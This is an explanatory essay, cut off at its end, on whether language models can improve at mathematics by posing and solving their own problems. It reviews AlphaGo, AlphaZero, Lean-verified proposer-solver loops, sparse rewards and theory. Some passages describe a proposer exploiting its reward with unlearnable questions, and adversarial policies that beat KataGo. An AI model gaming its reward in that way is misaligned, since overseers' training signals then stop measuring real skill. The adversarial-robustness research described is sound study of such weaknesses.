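# Self-play in mathematics: can a model improve by posing its own problems?

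## The proposal and the terms it needs

Self-play trains an artificial intelligence system on practice that it generates itself, by playing against itself or posing its own problems. The best-known system trained this way is DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules of the game, and within 24 hours of self-play had beaten a world-champion program at each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

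The same idea could be applied to mathematics. A language model, a system that learns to write text by learning to predict it, would invent problems, attempt them, train on the attempts that turned out right, and then invent harder ones. Could a model get better at mathematics this way, as AlphaZero did at chess, without people continually supplying problems? The idea predates today's models. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) sketched a contest in which two theorem-proving programs compete to prove more statements than each other. More recently, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared their own system to AlphaZero in *Absolute Zero* and gave two reasons for wanting such a system. There are too few experts who can write good problems and answers to scale up training that depends on them, and a system that surpassed people might learn little from the tasks people can set.

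### Reward, checking and benchmarks

A language model asked the same question eight times will usually write eight different answers, because it chooses each word partly at random. In reinforcement learning, a program scores these answers, and training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expert iteration is similar, but it keeps only the right answers, trains the model to reproduce them, and then samples new answers. Neither method requires anyone to write worked solutions.

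Both need a verifier, something that can reliably tell right from wrong millions of times over. The verifier may be a vote among the model's own answers, a run of a computer program or, most strictly, a proof checker such as Lean. Lean is a formal language in which a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. The Lean compiler accepts the proof only if every step follows, but it does not check whether the theorem is interesting or captures what its writer meant. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks checking signals from strong (proof checkers) to weak (a model's assessment of itself) and reports that the demonstrated strength of self-improvement follows the same order.

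Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing systems. A benchmark normally stays out of training, because a good score means little if the model has already practised on the problems. Target problems, by contrast, are the ones that training is meant to solve, and the solver works on them throughout. A benchmark can also include open problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a growing collection of statements in Lean that includes conjectures nobody had settled, and it has frozen subsets so that scores stay comparable as the collection grows.

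### The proposer-solver loop

In mathematical self-play, one model, or one role of a model, writes problems and another attempts them. Papers call the writer a conjecturer, challenger or proposer, and the other a prover or solver; proposer and solver are the plainest names. The two roles can share one set of parameters, as in *Absolute Zero*, or start as copies of one model and then train separately. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used separate training in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, where they ran their system on 3,323 target problems in Lean.

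In each round of that system, the proposer writes a simpler, related problem for each target problem the solver has not yet solved. The solver then writes eight attempted proofs of every problem, target and new, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. The solver's reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. The proposer's reward depends on how many of the eight attempts at its problem succeeded. In this system, that value is multiplied by a score for the problem's quality. Training then adjusts both roles, and the next round begins with a slightly better solver, for which slightly different problems are hard.

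Systems differ in what they give the proposer to start from. Zhao and colleagues show it a few of its own past tasks and ask for something different. *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) gives it a theorem the solver has already proved and a lemma from the proof. From the statement that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the *STP* proposer produced the more general claim that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The new statement is harder, but expanding the power also proves it.

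The proposer's reward should exclude problems the solver never solves, which can include false statements and nonsense, and problems it always solves, such as 2 + 2. The reward is usually based on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts at a problem that the verifier accepts. If the solver makes k attempts and c of them succeed, then s = c/k. The difficulty reward is 1 − s when s lies strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75.

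| Successes in 8 attempts | Solve rate s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues explain the rule by saying that tasks of moderate difficulty offer the richest feedback, but their formula favors harder problems than that suggests. The reward is highest for a problem the solver gets right exactly once, and it drops to zero if the solver never succeeds. Other systems use different cutoffs. Bailey and colleagues also give no reward for the easiest 30 percent of problems in each batch, and Dong and Ma train their proposer only on conjectures with a solve rate above 0 and at most one quarter, or one to eight successes in 32 attempts.

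The solve rate s is a rough measure. If the solver would get a problem right one time in a hundred, eight attempts will all fail about 92 percent of the time, so the problem usually scores the same as a false statement. The solve rate also doesn't measure how much a problem would teach. *CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a different proposer reward on the grounds that two tasks with equal solve rates can exercise different skills and contribute differently to the abilities that the training is supposed to build. The advantage of s is that it requires no extra computation, because the solver has to make the attempts anyway.

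### Why open problems alone do not train a model

Mathematicians have already written down many open problems, and *Formal Conjectures* puts some of them in a form that Lean can check. A simpler plan than self-play would be to train a solver on such a list with reinforcement learning until it solves the problems.

A common training method scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem: it takes the attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's spread. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. A success is then 0.75 above average, so training makes that proof more likely, while a failure is 0.25 below and becomes less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the differences are zero and the parameters do not change. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found 147 problems, out of 2,000 competition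 problems, that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed in all of 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of ordinary training on the full set, more than three quarters of those 147 still yielded no success in eight tries. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem. *Designing Game of Theorems* gives an extreme case, in which provers train on 100 theorems with known proofs and Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The provers improve until they can prove the 100 theorems, then stop improving because no small change to a prover makes any visible difference on Goldbach.

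More sophisticated algorithms do not obviously help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a path-finding puzzle on a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model had to list the route from the centre to a given tip. It solved none of these puzzles at the start, and still solved none after training with ordinary reinforcement learning or with any of three methods designed for sparse rewards. When the training mixture included an equal share of easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, the same ordinary algorithm learned the hard puzzles as well. Easier puzzles with two branches of five nodes, or five branches of two, did not help. In both cases the model learned only the easy half of the mixture, using shortcuts that fail on the large network, such as exploring two branches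 and then committing to an answer.

A single lucky success may not be enough either. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models (1.3 to 85 million parameters) in an artificial puzzle world. When the right action was rare, a model learned it in a given training run either everywhere or not at all. The outcome could be predicted before training from the expected number of groups of attempts that would contain a win for that action, and about 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. On physics and mathematics problems, the net gain from problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries was at most 2.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from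 finishing on time and from being right more often on problems the starting model could already sometimes solve.

The most quoted figure for wasted compute comes from theorem proving. Dong and Ma point out that 98.5 percent of the compute in *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) yielded no successful proof. That project ran expert iteration over about 82,000 Lean statements, most of them produced by autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The system spent 21,033 of its 21,364 days of processor time on the 83 percent of statements that it never proved or disproved. That is an average of more than seven hours for each unsettled statement and about half an hour for each settled one.

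Some of that time went on statements that even a perfect prover could not have proved. Dong and Ma read 20 randomly chosen unproved statements from the same family of problems and judged 13 of them unprovable as written, often because an assumption was missing. That part of the 98.5 percent is weak evidence about sparse reward. Dong and Ma's own measurement is better evidence. At one point in their training, with another proof checker called Isabelle, the solver wrote 2.5 million proofs for 79,000 unproved statements, and 131 were correct. So at most 131 of the statements, under 0.2 percent, gave any signal. By contrast, the solver proved at least 47 percent of the conjectures that their proposer wrote.

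Dong and Ma argue more broadly, without testing it, that a model is unlikely in principle to learn college-level techniques from high-school problems alone, and that there are probably too few open problems for training on some of them to help with harder ones. The argument also depends on the solver, because a model gets a training signal from any open problem it manages to solve, so a stronger model can learn from problems that a weaker one never solves.

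Sparse reward is a good reason to use intermediate problems but a weaker reason to have a model invent them. Prakash and Buvanesh overcame sparse reward with easier puzzles that they chose themselves, and Zhu and Han did so with hints. When Zhu and Han showed the small model the opening quarter of a stronger model's solution, the share of the 147 problems that it solved at least once in eight tries rose from 2.2 to 34 percent. Training on 128 of those problems, with the hints gradually withdrawn, matched or beat ordinary training on all 2,000. In self-play, the model has to choose the intermediate steps without help from a person or a stronger model, and the failed puzzle mixtures suggest that choosing them is most of the difficulty.

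### Three versions of the proposal

People who speak of self-play in mathematics may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The axioms-only version is the closest to AlphaZero. A system receives the formal rules of mathematics but no other human-written material, such as theorems or textbooks, and learns by posing statements and trying to prove them. Success would mean building a substantial body of mathematics from that start. The ambition behind this version still attracts money. In April 2026 Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, announced that it was backing Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver, first author on the AlphaZero paper, founded to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. The company's stated field is science and technology in general.

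Nearly all the experiments belong instead to the practice version, in which a model already trained on a huge amount of human text, including mathematics, poses its own training problems. The "zero data" in *Absolute Zero* means that nobody supplies tasks during self-play, but the underlying language model was pretrained as usual on human writing and code. The problems only need to be useful as practice. One of Dong and Ma's examples states that for whole numbers x and n, the remainder of xⁿ − 1 on division by x − 1 is at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the theorem is weak, and Dong and Ma doubt that any dataset would include it. It may still help as practice because it makes the solver connect algebra with number theory. This version works if the solver improves on benchmarks or target problems that it did not write.

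In the research version, the model poses conjectures that mathematicians would want settled for their own sake, whether or not any model learns from them. Dong and Ma are inspired by the widely held view that proposing a conjecture is as important as solving one, but they build the practice version. Benchmark scores do not measure success at the research version, and a stronger verifier does not address it either. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what deserves checking as a separate problem that comes before the checking. The difficulty reward even works against the research version, since a proposer that came up with Goldbach's conjecture would earn nothing because none of the solver's attempts would succeed.

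## What game-playing systems show, and where mathematics differs

The hope for self-play in mathematics comes largely from DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Each relied on less human knowledge than the one before.

### How the three programs learned

AlphaGo's training started with human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's next move 57 percent of the time, up from a previous best of 44.4 percent. They then had the network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Varying the opponents kept the network from specializing in beating its latest version. After this stage it won more than 80 percent of its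 games against the version trained only on human games.

Self-play also made up for a shortage of data. AlphaGo needed a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, because successive positions differ by one stone and share one outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and the two errors became nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, then one of the top professionals, 4–1. Dean (2026) recounts the match against Lee in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*.

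AlphaGo played better when its search used move suggestions from the network that had only imitated people than when it used those from the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) began with a network whose parameters were random, so its first games were random too. For any position, the network outputs p, a probability for each legal move, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player about to move.

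Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have already taken it. The bonus first steers simulations toward moves the network favors, then shrinks as N grows, so later simulations go increasingly to moves with a high Q. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in Q for every move along the path.

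The program then converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, and draws its move from them. These probabilities are usually much better than the network's own, p, because the search has followed up the network's first guesses and moved away from those that led to bad positions. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games. The final network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. The network can therefore learn from the search, even though the search relies only on the network and the rules.

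At the end of a game, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this quantity, the loss, over many positions:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. The second term is smallest when p equals π. Suppose a position has two moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the search gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The term is 1.19, and it falls to 0.61 if the network matches the search. The third term, with a small constant c, discourages large parameters, which helps prevent memorization. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better moves for the network to imitate.

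After 36 hours of self-play, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten Lee Sedol. A network with the same design that learned from human games predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

AlphaZero applied the same method to three games with almost no changes. Chess and shogi allow draws, so z can also be 0. AlphaGo Zero used the Go board's symmetry to multiply its data eightfold, but AlphaZero did not do this because chess has no such symmetry. The table takes the game counts and training times from the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues, and the chess and shogi matches from the published version, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

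| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used human data |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | won 91.2 percent of games against Elmo |
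| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times depended on 5,000 specialized processors playing games in parallel, averaging about 1,360 finished games a second for chess. The 2018 paper also describes a longer, 13-day Go run, in which AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours and won 61 percent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. The preprint's claim of superhuman play within 24 hours in all three games therefore holds in the published version for chess and shogi but not for Go.

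### What carries over

Whether AlphaZero's success at Go is evidence about mathematics depends on whether mathematics shares the properties of Go that the training needed. A mathematician writing in Boston Review describes an argument circulating among colleagues that AlphaZero solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is also a game, and therefore AI will solve mathematics. The argument is invalid because what is true of one game need not be true of another.

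Mathematics has some of these features. Dean describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end. Lean's rules are just as exact, and it can check a proof without a human judge. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, makes this his main argument in Asterisk. He writes that a proof checker can identify the faulty step in a proof, much as a chess engine can identify a losing move, but nothing comparable exists for an essay written by a language model. He adds that mathematics has a large human literature to learn from, so a system can combine imitation with self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaProof did.

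A solver can also attempt as many proofs as its computing budget allows. However, a Go program gets a new and suitable exercise whenever it plays another game, while a solver needs someone or something to choose what it should try to prove.

### Who sets the difficulty

A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and the opponent improves as the program does. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the best version so far generated the practice games, and a newer version replaced it only after winning 55 percent of the games between them, which kept opponents close in strength. Games that Silver and colleagues published from different stages of training show a progression that nobody designed. After three hours, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it showed a grasp of which groups of stones could survive, and after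 70 hours, it fought several battles at once across the board.

Laurent and Platzer (2022), in *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, identify the supply of training tasks as a basic obstacle to copying AlphaZero in theorem proving. Symmetric games provide an endless stream of tasks, but a theorem prover must be given statements that are relevant, varied and of suitable difficulty. They write that in some areas, generating interesting problems is at least as hard as solving existing ones.

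A short calculation shows how much difficulty matters. The common training method described earlier learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If the solver makes 8 independent attempts and each succeeds with probability s, all 8 succeed with probability s⁸ and all 8 fail with probability (1 − s)⁸. The chance of a mixture is therefore

1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸

| Chance s that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 8 attempts give a mixture |
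|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2 percent |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57.0 percent |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7 percent |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8 percent |

When the solver has even odds of success, almost every group of attempts teaches it something. When its chance is one in a thousand, more than 99 groups in 100 teach it nothing, and it needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Playing an equal opponent keeps a Go program near the top row of this table throughout training. A list of theorems does not guarantee this, and problems that start near the top move down the table as the solver improves and they become too easy.

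People can supply part of the missing curriculum. School exercises, competition problems and research questions already cover a wide range of difficulty, and Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding experiment succeeded once they chose suitable easier puzzles. Laurent and Platzer took a middle course. They worked on programs containing loops, where the solver must find an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts, stays true after each pass and implies the desired conclusion at the end. They first considered generating programs at random and discarding the invalid ones, but expected most to be invalid and most of the rest to be trivial.

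They therefore trained a proposer with an AlphaZero-style search. A random procedure first picks features for the next problem, such as a conditional statement inside the loop. The proposer then builds a valid problem with as many of those features as it can, and loses reward for each one it misses. Finally, a program makes random changes that keep the problem valid. Because the reward never depends on whether the solver fails, the proposer has no incentive to write impossible problems. However, the list of features, and therefore much of the curriculum, came from human experts.

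### Why posing problems cannot be a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game such as Go or chess, whatever one player wins the other loses. Idealized versions of self-play in two-player zero-sum games provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. No opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy, which in a symmetric game means that no opponent can do better than break even on average.

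Mathematics can be made into a game of this kind by giving the solver s and the proposer −s, so that the proposer gains when the solver fails, but the resulting equilibrium does not reward mathematical skill. Suppose a weak solver proves half of the easy problems and none of the hard ones, while a strong solver proves all the easy ones and half of the hard ones. The proposer can also pose false statements, on which both solvers score 0. No other kind of problem gives the proposer a higher score against either solver, so posing false statements is an equilibrium strategy, and strong and weak solvers do equally well against it. The convergence theorems still apply to this game, but they lead to this equilibrium.

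Requiring the proposer to know a solution rules out false statements, but the proposer can still pose problems that the solver has no realistic chance of solving. For example, it could multiply two 300-digit primes and ask for the factors. The proposer would know the answer, but the solver would fail every time and learn nothing. A chess player cannot win by giving the opponent a lost position at the start, because both sides begin from the same position and can use the same moves.

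The difficulty reward avoids this trap. For every value of s above 0, the proposer's 1 − s and the solver's s still add up to 1, so the two roles compete as in a zero-sum game on problems the solver sometimes proves. At s = 0 both get nothing, so both get more reward from a problem the solver can occasionally solve than from one it never can. This shared incentive makes the arrangement workable, but it also means the guarantees for zero-sum games no longer apply.

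Without them, a proposer can earn high rewards while the solver learns nothing. Suppose the verifier checks only the final answer, and the proposer asks a question with eight equally plausible answers and no way to work out which is right. Each guess by the solver has about a one in eight chance of being correct. If the solver guesses eight times per question, at least one guess is right about two times in three, and the proposer then collects a reward, usually close to the maximum. This could continue indefinitely, because the solver can't learn anything that would make the question easier.

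Adversarial training has a related problem in games that are not zero-sum. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes players that learn to sabotage themselves, blocking the task instead of exposing a real weakness in another player. One of the methods tested was PAIRED, which rewards an adversary for finding tasks that one learner can do and another cannot. In one test game, a player trained this way averaged a reward of 0.13 at the end of training, compared with 0.93 when the method included a safeguard against sabotage. The game was small and involved no mathematics, but the result shows that methods that rely on opposed interests can fail badly when those interests partly coincide.

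### What a failed attempt teaches

Every game in AlphaGo Zero's training ended with a result. Play stopped when both players passed, one resigned, or the game exceeded a maximum length, and the program then scored the board. AlphaZero counted over-long chess and shogi games as draws. Each position in millions of games therefore came with a correct label for v to learn from. Even a badly played game of Go has a winner, so every self-play game provides an example of one side beating an equally strong opponent.

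A proof search that finds nothing gives much less information. The statement may be false, or true but unprovable from the axioms. It may also have a proof that is too long to find within the time limit, or a short one that the solver missed. The failed search doesn't show which of these is the case. Searching for a disproof as well is a partial remedy, because it can identify some false statements. The *InternLM2.5-StepProver* project did this and still left most of its statements unsettled.

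The difference is greatest at the start of training. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because a Go player has at most 362 options at each turn, one for each point on the board plus a pass, and random games still finish. Laurent and Platzer note that existing proof assistants offer infinitely many possible actions, which makes random exploration hopeless. A random string of symbols will almost never be a valid proof of anything interesting. This is a serious obstacle for the axioms-only version of the proposal, but the practice version avoids it because a pretrained language model can solve some problems from the start.

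### The goal, and what counts as a test

The goal in Go never changes, and Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero on the same game it had practised, with the same board, rules and starting position, so improving in practice meant improving on the test. AlphaZero also played well from positions that people had chosen. In the 2018 evaluation, it beat Stockfish from each of the most popular human chess openings, although it had reached some of them far more often than others in training.

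A solver that trains on problems it generated is usually tested on problems from another source. It may become excellent at a family of inequalities that its proposer often generates without improving at the number theory in a benchmark. Training language models on actual games and then testing them on mathematics requires skills to transfer even further. Target problems reduce the gap between training and testing, because they set the goal from outside and the proposer only has to write statements that help the solver reach it.

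AlphaGo Zero shows why the choice of test matters. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves and the results of their games more accurately than the self-play network did. Self-play would have looked like the worse method if the aim had been to play like a person. Because the aim was to win, drifting away from human habits did no harm and probably helped. A mathematical system that drifted toward problems no person cares about could also become very good at them, but that skill would be worth much less.

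The essay in Boston Review takes the objection further, arguing that mathematicians want understanding more than a list of true statements. It quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof "is a proof that makes us wiser." In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a large one. Lean likewise accepts obscure and illuminating proofs equally, though mathematicians value them very differently. This is a strong objection to treating self-play as a complete model of mathematical research. It matters less to the practice version of self-play, because a fixed benchmark can measure its success.

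### Gaps that self-play left in Go

Go meets all the conditions that mathematics lacks, so any weaknesses that remain after self-play in Go cannot come from a missing curriculum or an unclear goal. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by AlphaZero-style self-play. They trained an adversary program against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary learned only from its own moves, but could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

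Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, and they blocked this with a hand-written rule. The next one lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. With 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

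The adversary loses to amateur Go players, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Game theorists call such a cycle non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and they already knew that self-play may fail to converge in games with these cycles. The result was still a surprise because some had argued that cycles become rare in real games as skill increases.

People can use the trick too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) describes a win by Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who worked on the study and learned the method from the adversary's games. Using it without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and once won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage over people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading professional, beat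 it by four and a half points with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, after losing the previous game on the same terms, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026).

KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of its games against the repaired program when that program used 4,096 simulations per move.

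Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough repairs. They attacked newer KataGo networks, which the developers had trained with more of these special starting positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and the defending program trained against it. Finally, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge groups of stones by local patterns that fail on large rings. New adversaries beat all of these programs.

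| Program under attack | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Program's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift": KataGo gives away two stones | 91 percent | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65 percent | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 56 percent | 65,536 |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 81 percent | 512 |
| Program with a vision transformer | ring | 78 percent | 65,536 |

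The repairs helped somewhat. The ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 percent of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organization FAR.AI. The new attack on the program from the nine rounds won 4 percent at 4,096 simulations, although the adversary from the final round still won 42 percent at 65,536. Defending against any one known attack was easy, but the programs failed to learn the general idea of a ring, which a person can explain to a novice. The trick may still work. In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately foolish style, as 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported, though this was a remark, not a test.

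Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes. They did not test this directly. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional network cannot be the sole cause. That leaves AlphaZero-style training, or deep learning in general, as possible explanations. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, which would take more computation.

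The same risk applies to a model that writes its own mathematics problems, since it may never pose the ones that would reveal what it cannot do. Problems from outside, such as a benchmark written by people, serve the same purpose as an independently trained adversary. Nothing corrected KataGo's estimate of its winning chances until the ring was captured. In Lean, by contrast, the checker rejects a wrong proof however confident the solver is, so a blind spot leaves some theorems unproved but does not cause wrong proofs to be accepted.

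## What theory says about learning from self-posed problems

Checking proofs in Lean can keep a solver from learning false ones, but it does not show that a model can learn anything new from problems it wrote itself. The convergence results for zero-sum games do not settle this either, because the proposer and solver have partly shared interests. Other theoretical work studies what a model can gain from its own output and when those gains continue.

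### Whether a closed loop can add information

The main objection comes from information theory. Let W stand for the truths of mathematics and X for a model's parameters, which contain some information about W. The model computes everything it writes, Y, from X. The data processing inequality then states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training on Y therefore cannot tell the model more about W than it already had.

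A second version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can list every possible proof in order of length, check each one and print the theorems whose proofs are valid. By this measure, all the theorems that follow from a set of axioms together contain barely more information than the axioms.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept these inequalities but show that, by either measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing from its games, because the rules of chess and its training algorithm are both simple to describe. Yet its network holds megabytes of parameters and plays better than any human. Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect play from the rules. A real learner cannot do that, so it can gain new information from the results of a long computation.

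Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a learner with limited time. Among all models P that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E(log 1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the number of bits still needed to describe the data X with the model's help. They define epiplexity as the value of the first term when the sum is at its minimum. It measures the reusable structure the learner can extract, while the second term measures what still looks random to the learner.

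They tested the idea by training language models on the output of three cellular automata, in which a fixed rule computes each new row of cells from the last. Under rule 15, the models soon learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the output looked random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computation. All three rules are short and deterministic, so computation alone can create something learnable, though not every computation does. A proposer can likewise write problems that are too repetitive to teach anything or too hard to learn from. Epiplexity also measures only how much a model absorbs, which may not help with a particular task.

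The verifier supplies the rest of the reply. Lean is a fixed program, so it adds little by the classical measures, but a solver that cannot predict Lean's verdict learns something from each one. If a solver succeeds at a rate s and nothing else helps to predict the outcome, one verdict carries

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when s is one half, 0.54 bits when s is one eighth, 0.08 bits when s is one hundredth, and nothing when the solver always succeeds or always fails. A verifier can still miss some errors. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, point out that running a program shows what the code does and not what it should do, so a false belief built into the problem can survive the loop.

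### Training on a model's own agreement

Some systems have no outside verifier and reward answers that the model itself favors. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple case in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gave it. Training maximizes this reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model raises each original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to 1. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening.

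Suppose a model gives one response to a question with probability 0.4 and three others with probability 0.2 each. With β = 1, training squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the most likely response rises to 57 percent and the others fall to 14 percent each. With β = 0.25, the most likely response rises to 91 percent and the others fall to about 3 percent each. Accuracy on this question then rises from 40 to 91 percent if the most likely response is correct, but falls from 20 to about 3 percent if one of the others is. Training makes the same change in both cases because it does not depend on which response is correct.

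Sharpening can still help, because a model can often produce better answers than it ordinarily gives. Finding a model's most probable response is computationally hard in the worst case, since that response may not start with the most probable first word. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question from seven models on six tasks and kept the response with the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable next word at every step. On a set of competition problems, one model's correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues then trained some of the models on their selected responses, which made part of the gain permanent.

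The simplest form of this training samples many responses from the model, keeps the one the model rates highest and trains the model on it. This works only if the starting model gives its highest-rated response enough probability for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement, but the target is still the response that the starting model rates highest.

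Training on Lean's verdicts can make a correct proof that starts with a probability of 0.03 more likely than a wrong one that starts at 0.4. Sharpening cannot reverse the model's preferences in this way, although the solver must still produce the correct proof at least once for training on verdicts to work. Where no checker exists, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, look for a signal that does not depend on the model's own scores. They train a judge to prefer the solver's answer over the proposer's on the same task, because only the solver has been trained to answer.

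### Conditions for continued learning

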